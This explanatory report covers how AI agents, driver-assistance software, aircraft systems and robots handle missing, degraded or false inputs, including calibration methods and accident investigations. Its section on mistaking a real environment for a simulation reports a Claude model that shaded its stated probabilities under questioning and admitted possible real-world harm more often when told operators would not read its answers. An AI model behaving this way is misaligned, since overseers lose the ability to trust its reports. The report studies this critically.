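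### Confidence after a search and after a calculation

Tools can affect an agent's confidence even when nobody tampers with them. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three settings: without tools, with tools it was told to use, and with tools it had learned to use through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The table gives the model's average stated confidence in its answers to the questions it got wrong in all three settings.

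| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the difference in feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, so the agent learns that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns results, and they tend to share words with the question even when they don't answer it. The agent may then treat having searched as a reason to be confident.

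The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics. Telling the model to use code also lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63% to 49%, so some of the fall in confidence may reflect trouble with the tool. The effect of search also varies by subject. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that search consistently helped with economics and sports but often made no difference or did harm with politics and with science and technology.

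Code did not make the agent well calibrated either. On AIME 2024, the trained agent was right 18% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.69. Error messages also do not protect against the fault that Yang and colleagues created, in which the program runs normally but prints a false number.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to report better confidence. An obvious reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence q. With zero stated confidence, a correct answer and a wrong one both earn 0. An agent that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², so a 20% chance of success is worth only 0.04, and the agent has little reason to attempt hard questions. Training with this reward cut the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on Natural Questions to 0.09, but its accuracy was only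 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary training.

Their alternative separates the rewards for right and wrong answers:

- **Correct answer:** 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- **Wrong answer:** −β₂ × q²

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the agent still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true probability of success, p. With both set to 1, that expected reward is p + p², so a 20% chance of success gives 0.24.

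With the new reward, the same model scored 45.5% accuracy on Natural Questions, with an ECE of 0.30, down from 0.53 after ordinary training. Its AUROC for detecting its own errors rose from 0.60 to 0.70, so the training did more than lower every confidence score by the same amount. ECE also fell from 0.61 to 0.19 on questions the model had not trained on, and calibration improved when the agents searched the live web. When the agents used code to solve math problems, calibration improved less on the hardest ones, and ECE on AIME 2024 fell only from 0.69 to 0.57.

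These findings come from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The agents also trained with a search engine that returned ordinary, imperfect results, so they learned how often such results mislead but never encountered a deliberately falsified tool during training.

### Mistaking a real environment for a simulation

An instruction can also be a false input if it misdescribes the agent's situation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined runs in which its Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

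One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as simulated even as evidence built up that they were real. Anthropic later showed each tool output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified new evidence as real at only about 1% of steps. At 72% of steps it treated the evidence as part of the simulation, and at the rest it didn't address the question.

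Some of this difference is reasonable. The instructions gave the model, but not the separate copies, a strong prior for a simulation, and a good simulation would also produce realistic outputs. But a simulation detailed enough to explain all the evidence is unlikely, and the model should have become less sure as the evidence accumulated. Instead, it often took realistic details as signs of an elaborate simulation. Another Claude model did test whether the internet was real, but concluded that it was using a complete replica and only later realised its mistake.

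Mythos 5's stated probabilities also changed without new evidence. It put the chance that its surroundings were real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when the questioner asked why it was continuing despite that chance.

Anthropic doubts that such statements were entirely sincere. When a question included an assurance that the operators would not read the answer, the share of answers admitting possible real-world harm rose from 13% to 27%. Analyses of the model's internal activity also gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

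## What has happened when vehicles and aircraft relied on failing sensors?

When a search tool returns a false result, an agent usually has time to check it. When a sensor fails on a moving car or aircraft, there may be only seconds to respond. Whether the failure causes an accident depends on four steps:

- **Sensing:** a sensor delivers readings, which may be degraded or wrong.
- **Noticing:** software or a person detects the problem.
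- **Reporting:** a warning reaches whoever has to respond.
- **Acting:** that person or program responds correctly and in time.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that can drive the car but requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla's cars used to have both cameras and radar, but in mid-2021 the company began switching to cameras alone. It also introduced "degradation detection" software, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is poor.

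In October 2024, after four crashes, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

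A late alert can be as useless as none. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car covers 45 metres before braking and another 56 metres while stopping. The alert must therefore come at least 3.4 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. Software that correctly lowers its confidence estimate for its cameras one second before impact is calibrated at that moment, but too late to prevent the crash.

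The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla later estimated that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them.

There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

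### An investigation that is still open

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is concerned about both the original and updated versions of the detection software, and it is examining six more incidents that may be related.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 requests. In several of them, the agency asks which kinds of poor visibility the software can't recognise, how long it takes to recognise the others, and how many correct detections, misses and false alarms it produced in tests. The agency also asks about changes that Tesla made to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases. Any alarm threshold involves this trade-off between false alarms and misses, including those in the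 residual tests for a faulty beacon.

NHTSA also asked Tesla how confident the software has to be before it alerts the driver, and why the company changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The agency thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It also asked Tesla to assess 15 public statements, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", a claim that gives drivers who believe it less reason to watch for fog.

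One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying only on cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss. This is a guess, because the document's contents aren't public.

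Tesla originally had until 12 August to respond. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those about the radar document, the individual crashes and the alerts. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which runs to mid-October 2026, lists no recall or closure in this case.

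NHTSA calls the problem an "alleged defect", since an open investigation does not mean it has found one. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but NHTSA also closes cases without a recall. On the day it sent Tesla the 24 requests, it closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

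### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla says drivers using FSD must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). In April 2025 the company announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have it.

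Musk argues that radar made the system worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which he wrote that Tesla turned radar off because vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. In private messages published by Electrek, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek disputes.

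His argument could be right about a particular radar and program. If Tesla's software gave its radar more weight than the radar's errors justified, removing the radar could have made the cars safer on average. But an average over all driving can hide a loss of safety in fog, just as a pooled calibration score can hide overconfidence in fog.

Radar would also help the software notice when its cameras are failing. Fog and dust affect radar much less than cameras, so if the radar detects a vehicle where the cameras show an empty road, the software has evidence that something is wrong. Without radar, it has to detect camera problems from the images alone, which is possible in principle because fog and glare usually change how an image looks.

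### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. A control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down automatically when the measured angle was too large. It used the reading from only one sensor and didn't compare it with the reading from the other.

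On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated one of the plane's sensors while refurbishing it, and the airline's maintenance crew didn't catch the error after installing the sensor.

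The other sensor gave a different reading, so the aircraft had the information needed to detect the fault. The previous generation of 737s had a standard alert for such disagreements, but the alert did not work on the Lion Air aircraft. AIN (2019), an aviation news service, reports that the Indonesian investigators named the lack of a working alert as a contributing factor.

The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, but the crew's defect entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the cause, according to a summary of the official Indonesian report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019).

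The pilots of flight 610 didn't know what MCAS was when it pushed the nose down, because neither their manuals nor their training covered it. Boeing had followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Lion Air crew took longer, and investigators found that they didn't understand the malfunction or know how to resolve it.

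Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another angle-of-attack sensor failure. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the left sensor's readings went wrong 10 seconds after the pilots raised the nose for take-off. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. His displayed speed fell from 170 to 156 knots, while the marking for the minimum safe speed rose to 170 knots, 9 knots above the aircraft's true speed. One faulty sensor caused all these warnings, though they seemed to confirm one another. According to AirInsight, the pilots again received no alert that the two sensors disagreed.

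Investigators still disagree about why that sensor failed. The Ethiopian authorities blamed an electrical problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board disputes this but accepts their finding about the role of MCAS (AIN, 2023).

Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract with the control column. Requiring agreement avoids the need to identify which sensor is right. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. The old version, which used one sensor, would activate wrongly once in 100,000 flights, and the new one about once in 10 billion. A common cause, such as a repair shop that miscalibrates both sensors, would make false activations much more frequent. The FAA's (2022) review of the aircraft's return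 to service listed the use of a single sensor as its first safety issue and repeated MCAS activation as its second.

### The handover on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The French investigators' report, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), traces the crash to the aircraft's Pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the measured airspeeds were temporarily inconsistent.

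Unlike MCAS, this aircraft's software detected the fault and stopped acting on the bad readings. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the airspeed data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The disconnection also alerted the crew to a problem but didn't indicate how to respond.

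BEA found that the copilots made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft and didn't connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. They also didn't recognise the approaching stall or the stall itself. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes before the readings failed and returned 90 seconds after they failed, when the aircraft was already stalling. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first incorrect readings.

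Regulators knew that ice could block the airspeed probes but had not required their replacement, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. When the automatic system handed over control, they had to fly with those same readings and less automatic protection. An automatic system that hands over control when its inputs fail is therefore safe only if the people taking over can manage without those inputs.

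The stall warning on flight 447, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds, was correct, but the one on the Ethiopian flight was false. Always trusting stall warnings, or always doubting them, would have been wrong on one of the two flights. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have given the Ethiopian crew a reason to doubt their warning.

### Why accidents can't give failure rates

A detailed accident investigation can show how a sensor fault leads to harm and how severe the harm can be. One crash is enough to establish that a single false reading can make an aircraft push its own nose down. But accidents can't show how often sensors fail or how often software catches the failure, because many failures cause no harm and leave little or no record. The Lion Air aircraft had similar problems on the flight before its crash but landed safely. If the next flight had also landed safely,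 the only trace might have been an incomplete entry in a maintenance log.

Crashes also overrepresent the sensor failures that software misses. Suppose cars meet blinding glare 100,000 times, and the software warns the driver in time in 99% of cases. If 1 in 100 unwarned episodes ends in a crash, but only 1 in 100,000 warned ones does, about ten crashes will happen without a timely warning for every one that happens with a warning. At that ratio, there is a more than 40% chance that nine randomly chosen crashes would all lack a timely warning. The nine crashes in the Tesla investigation therefore can't show whether Tesla's software usually works, especially since NHTSA was looking for crashes similar to the first four.

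Software that warned drivers only half the time would cause about 500 crashes in the same example. The crash counts distinguish the two programs only if we know how many times the cars met glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let it calculate crashes per mile. To calculate how often the software misses glare or fog, NHTSA would also need a record of the glare and fog episodes that ended safely. Reporting calibration separately for each input condition requires the same kind of record.

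Investigators can collect some of these uneventful cases. In its investigation of flight 447, BEA studied other times when Airbus A330s and A340s temporarily lost their airspeed readings, or received anomalous ones, while cruising.

For cars, even the record of crashes is incomplete. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about crashes in which a Tesla system was reportedly engaged. Missing records also make it hard to show that a system is safe. In a letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised Tesla for relying on incomplete statistics to claim that FSD is far safer than human drivers.

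## Which methods make confidence fall when an input is lost or degraded?

When a car's camera is blinded, the driver can take over in time only if the software's confidence falls as soon as the view gets worse. General corrections such as temperature scaling don't ensure this. Temperature scaling made one small vision-language model more overconfident in the dark. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that tie confidence to the inputs available to the model.

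### Penalising confidence that rises

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* that classifiers with several inputs often became more confident when they lost one. They used five datasets to test two types of classifier designed to cope with missing inputs. Removing an input raised confidence in 3% to 44% of cases, depending on the classifier and dataset. The classifiers relied too much on one input in some cases and on another in others, so giving the same input less weight in every case would not have solved the problem.

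Their remedy adds a penalty during training. The program removes inputs from each example one at a time and compares the classifier's confidence before and after:

penalty = max(0, confidence with fewer inputs − confidence with more inputs).

If removing the sound from a video raises the classifier's confidence from 0.80 to 0.85, the penalty is 0.05. If confidence falls or stays the same, there is no penalty. When the researchers instead rewarded every fall in confidence, the classifier learned to give extremely low confidence whenever an input was missing, even if the remaining inputs were enough to determine the answer.

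The penalty made rises in confidence less common in all ten combinations of classifier and dataset, but the effect varied widely. In the best case, the share of cases where confidence rose fell from 39% to 8%, and in another it fell only from 34% to 30%. The penalty also made the classifiers more robust to noise. On one dataset, accuracy with heavy noise in one input rose from 71% to 81%.

However, an ideal agent would sometimes break the rule behind this penalty. Suppose an obstacle is present half the time, and two independent sensors each report correctly 90% of the time whether it is there. The sensors agree on 82% of occasions. The agent should then be 98.8% confident, and losing either sensor should lower this to 90%. On the other 18% they disagree, so the agent should be 50% confident, and losing either sensor should raise its confidence to 90%, which the penalty would discourage.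 Ma and colleagues justify their rule by noting that an extra input can't reduce the information about the answer, but this holds only on average.

A low rate of rises also doesn't show good calibration, since a classifier that always reports 99% confidence never breaks the rule.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible answers, which should grow when the agent knows less. To build sets that contain the true answer 90% of the time, an engineer follows four steps:

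1. Collect N held-out cases, meaning cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one at position 0.9 × (N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

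With 99 held-out cases, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. For a clear photograph, the model might assign 95% to a pedestrian and 5% to a cyclist, so the set contains only the pedestrian. In fog, it might assign 60% and 40%, so the set contains both.

The guarantee follows from the ranks of 100 scores, one for the new case and one for each of the 99 held-out cases. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model gets a high threshold and large sets.

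The guarantee requires the new case to resemble the held-out ones. If those all had a working camera and the new one doesn't, the guarantee no longer applies. If the held-out set includes both kinds of case, the guarantee holds only on average across the two, as with the pooled threshold for the two hospitals.

### A separate threshold for each pattern of inputs

The solution is to group the held-out cases by which inputs are present and calculate a threshold for each group. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) combines this with a neural network that counts the evidence from each input separately.

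For each input, the network produces an amount of evidence, zero or more, for each of the K possible answers. Each input's uncertainty, called vacuity, is K / (K + total evidence). With two possible answers, an input that gives 8 units of evidence to one and none to the other has a vacuity of 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2. A missing input gives no evidence and has a vacuity of 1. If two inputs give the same answer a and b units of evidence, the combined amount is a + b + ab/K, so a missing input leaves the other's evidence unchanged. The network also draws evidence from a representation that mixes the available inputs. The error score for the conformal step is 1 minus the probability of the true answer, plus a multiple of the combined vacuity.

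Moayedikia tested this system on written and spoken digits, sentiment in videos, and humour in talks. The target was 90% coverage, and the comparison system used a single pooled threshold.

| Task | Threshold | Coverage with all inputs | Coverage with some missing | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10 answers) | Pooled | 89% | 67% | 1.79 |
| Digits | Separate | 89% | 89% | 5.65 |
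| Sentiment (7 answers) | Pooled | 88% | 94% | 4.55 |
| Sentiment | Separate | 89% | 90% | 4.72 |
| Humour (2 answers) | Pooled | 90% | 95% | 1.83 |
| Humour | Separate | 91% | 90% | 1.72 |

With separate thresholds, coverage was between 87.7% and 92.2% for each combination of inputs in these three tasks. In a simulation with four inputs, it ranged from 85.6% to 94.7% across 15 combinations.

The comparison probably understates how well pooling can work. The pooled threshold covered only 74% of all digit cases, but one fitted to the same mix of complete and incomplete cases as the test would have covered about 90%. Coverage would still have been uneven, but the overall shortfall would have been smaller.

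Good coverage also doesn't make the sets useful. On the humour task, a program with no information could reach 90% coverage by giving both answers 80% of the time and one at random otherwise. Its average set size would be 1.80, hardly larger than the 1.72 in the table. The sets are that large because the model is only 58% accurate across all combinations of inputs.

### When an input is present but wrong

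To use separate thresholds, the system must know which inputs are present. If a microphone delivers a clear recording of the wrong digit, the system counts the audio as present and uses the threshold for complete inputs. Moayedikia did not test such faults.

The evidence formula doesn't reliably expose them either. Suppose the image gives 8 units of evidence to one of two possible answers, and the sound gives 8 units to the other. The combined probabilities are 50% each, which reflects the conflict. But vacuity falls from 0.2 with the image alone to 0.11 with both, because the formula adds up all the evidence even when it conflicts.

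If the held-out cases contain the same faults at the same rate, the guarantee holds again, but only on average. For example, coverage could be 94% when the microphone works and 54% in the one case in ten when it fails, which averages 90%. The system then accounts for how often faults occur but can't detect when one is present, like the robot that has a figure for how often its detector sticks but no warning light.

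The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of inputs. M inputs have 2^M − 1 combinations with at least one input present, so four inputs give 15 groups and ten give 1,023. Moayedikia estimates that each group needs about 100 cases for a stable threshold, so ten inputs would need over 100,000 cases. Engineers can merge similar groups, but the guarantee then holds only on average over each merged group.

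Deleting inputs from complete cases can fill the rare groups, but real inputs don't always go missing at random. A camera that drops frames mainly in fog produces harder cases than a program that deletes frames regardless of the weather, so a threshold fitted to the deleted frames may be too low.

### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

A vision-language model can get a question wrong because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly from what it saw. A single confidence figure doesn't distinguish these errors, so *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to report two. The model first describes the image and states its visual confidence v, then reasons about the question, states its reasoning confidence r and answers. Its overall confidence is the harmonic mean, 2vr / (v + r), which is closer to the lower figure than the ordinary average is. With v = 0.2 and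 r = 0.9, the harmonic mean is 0.33 and the ordinary average is 0.55.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and penalise the squared error of the overall confidence. They also needed a target for visual confidence, but had no labels showing which image descriptions were right. They built the target from two measurements:

- **Dependence on the image:** they hid 80% of the image and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed. If they hardly change, the model may not be using the image.
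- **Certainty:** they measured how strongly the model favoured particular words when it had the whole image.

The table gives averages over 13 sets of questions. "Best alternative" is the strongest of the other methods the researchers tried.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Original | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Best alternative | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
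| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Best alternative | 73.1% | 0.171 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

Asking for two figures alone made almost no difference. Without the visual target, the smaller model's ECE was 0.164, compared with 0.167 for a similar method with one figure. Adding the target lowered it to 0.121. Also penalising uncertain words in the descriptions more heavily when the model got a question wrong lowered it to 0.098.

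Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from a set of mathematics problems to make them visually unanswerable. Average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70 in the original 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.94 to 0.53 with single-figure training, and from 0.83 to 0.22 with VL-Calibration. VL-Calibration made confidence respond much more strongly to a missing image. The comparison doesn't include how often the model can guess the answer from the text, so it can't show whether 0.22 is the right level. With the images, the VL-Calibration model was right 75% of the time, so its confidence of 0.83 was still about 8 points too high.

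The training program scales the visual target relative to the other descriptions in the same batch, so an average description gets a target of about one half, however well or badly the model sees. This makes the target better for ranking descriptions than for giving the probability that one is right. On 1,500 descriptions judged by Gemini 3 Pro, the measurements behind the target distinguished right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.75. They also don't detect a faulty image, because a sharp X-ray of the wrong patient would still change the model's description, and the model could be very certain of what it saw.

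### Safety margins for a walking robot

A robot can act on its uncertainty by keeping further away from obstacles. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the extra distance for a four-legged robot walking through rooms full of chairs. An AI model draws boxes around the chairs it detects with a depth camera, and the researchers calculated how much to enlarge the boxes.

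Researchers simulated 400 rooms. Each room's error score was the smallest enlargement that made the boxes cover every visible obstacle from all of 400 possible robot positions. The threshold for covering 85% of new rooms was 0.75 metres. When they averaged the errors over positions instead, the threshold was only 0.05 metres.

The two figures differ so much because a single bad view can cause a collision, and averaging hides it. The robot's route also determines which views it gets, so its views may be worse than the average. A score based on the worst position holds wherever the robot goes. To keep the large margin from blocking every route, the robot combines its views as it walks and treats an area as occupied only if every box so far has covered it.

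With this method, the robot had no collisions in 100 simulated rooms. In 30 real rooms it was safe 90% of the time, while the averaging method led to collisions in half. At a faster speed, it collided in 3 of 15 rooms, compared with 10 of 15 for averaging. Three of 15 is 20%, slightly above the permitted 15%, but a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would collide in at least 3 of 15 rooms about 40% of the time.

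The margin reduces a passage 1.8 metres wide to about 0.4 metres of usable space. It is also fixed in advance, so it does not grow if the camera's lens gets dirty. Mei and colleagues assume that obstacles don't move and that new rooms resemble the simulated ones. Their guarantee for the boxes covers only obstacles in view, so the route planner has to treat hidden areas as unknown.

### Robots that predict a range of clearances

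*MonoMPC* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2025) lets the margin vary from moment to moment. The wheeled robot has one ordinary camera, and an AI model estimates distances from its images, often inaccurately. A second model predicts the mean and variance of the smallest clearance for each movement the robot could make over the next five seconds. A planner then weighs the risk of collision against progress towards the goal.

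Suppose the robot needs 0.35 metres of clearance, and the model predicts 0.6 metres for some path. If the prediction's standard deviation is 0.1 metres, the chance of too little clearance is 0.6%, but if it is 0.3 metres, the chance is 20%. The higher risk is a reason to choose another path or a slower speed. In tests, the robot slowed down near obstacles and sped up in open space.

Ordinary training made the predicted ranges too wide, so free space looked dangerous and the planner often couldn't find an acceptable route. The researchers therefore added a second training signal that corrected the model when its range implied a high risk on a path that a laser scanner showed to be safe, or a low risk on an unsafe one. Over 60 runs, the robot collided in 6.6% with this signal and 28.3% without it. Training that made the ranges collapse to almost nothing led to collisions in 41.5%.

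The mean predictions were similar with and without the second signal, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the improvement to narrower ranges. Too much uncertainty can therefore cause collisions, just as too little can. But the experiments counted collisions and didn't measure how often the true clearance fell within the predicted range.

According to Research in Estonia's *A robot that knows what it doesn't know*, an article by the lead researcher, the robot keeps working in low light but has no memory of what it saw a moment ago. Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation*, show why memory matters with a case in which the older model rated a path as safe although it passed 0.115 metres from an obstacle that had just left the camera's view. The camera was working, but it could no longer see the obstacle, and the model did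 not allow for this.

The new model also uses images from the previous two seconds. In three obstacle courses, with 30 runs each, the new robot collided in 0% to 7% of runs and the older one in 23% to 70%. The new robot also plans its routes differently, so its memory may explain only part of the improvement. The obstacles never moved, and the researchers have yet to test the system with a covered camera or motion blur.

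### When a missing input is worth obtaining

An agent that is missing an input can sometimes get it, for example by turning its camera or ordering another medical scan. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the new reading is to change the agent's decision, and how much the change would help. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. To calculate it, the agent works out the best decision for each reading it might get, averages the expected results weighted by how likely each reading is, and subtracts the result it expects from its best decision now. A second call to a broken tool has little value if it will return the same error.

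For the warehouse robot, a collision is three times as bad as a stop. Without a detector, it should always drive on. Over 1,000 occasions it then hits 100 obstacles, which is as bad as 300 stops. With a working detector, it stops 180 times and hits 10 obstacles, which is as bad as 210 stops. The detector therefore saves the equivalent of 90 stops per 1,000 readings, so the robot should use it if taking a reading is less than 0.09 times as bad as a stop.

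If the detector sticks "on" 20% of the time, a robot that accounts for the fault gains nothing from a reading, because it drives on even when the detector fires. A robot that ignores the fault would still expect the detector to save it the equivalent of 90 stops, but it would actually stop 344 times and hit 8 obstacles. Its total loss would be equivalent to 368 stops, which is worse than having no detector.

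The calculation also requires the agent to know what the missing input is likely to show, given the inputs it has. Moayedikia suggests collecting the inputs with high vacuity, which is simpler but doesn't separate useful missing inputs from useless ones, because all of them have a vacuity of about 1. Averages over past cases are more informative. On the humour task, adding text to sound and video raised accuracy from 55.7% to 60.7%, while adding sound to text and video raised it only from 58.6% to 60.7%.

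Lower average vacuity doesn't guarantee better decisions. On the sentiment task, adding sound and video to text reduced combined vacuity from 0.242 to 0.173, but accuracy stayed at 45.3%. Moayedikia acknowledges that vacuity doesn't show whether obtaining an input would shrink the set of answers in a particular case.

### What each method must know about the failure

The methods differ most in what their designers have to know before anything fails.

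| Method | What it needs in advance | When confidence can stay too high |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on rising confidence | Inputs that are all informative, and training with some removed | An input is present but wrong |
| Conformal prediction, one threshold | Held-out cases with the same mix of conditions as new ones | One condition is harder than the average |
| Conformal prediction, separate thresholds | Enough cases for each combination, and a reliable record of which inputs are present | An input is present but wrong |
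| VL-Calibration | Training questions with known answers, and a way to hide parts of the image | A sharp image shows the wrong thing |
| Enlarged boxes | Rooms and sensor errors like those the robot will meet | The sensor gets worse after calibration |
| Predicted clearances | True distances from a better sensor during training | An obstacle is outside the views the model uses |
| Value of information | How likely each reading is in each state of the world | The sensor has an unknown fault |

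Missing inputs are the easiest failure to prepare for, because software can often detect them and engineers can create examples by deleting data. Degraded inputs take more work because fog, glare and darkness all vary in severity. Methods that replace a lost image with imagined features, such as the Latent Imagination Module, need a signal that the image is missing.

For faulty inputs, an engineer can run a fault test, such as comparing each reading with a prediction, and set separate thresholds for "alarm" and "no alarm". The held-out cases should be grouped by the test's result, even where that result was wrong. The test will miss some faults, but it will miss them among the held-out cases too, so the "no alarm" threshold allows for them. Coverage is then at least 90% on average after each result, provided that new cases contain the same kinds of fault at the same rates. A new kind of fault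 that doesn't set off the alarm can still produce a small set that contains only wrong answers.
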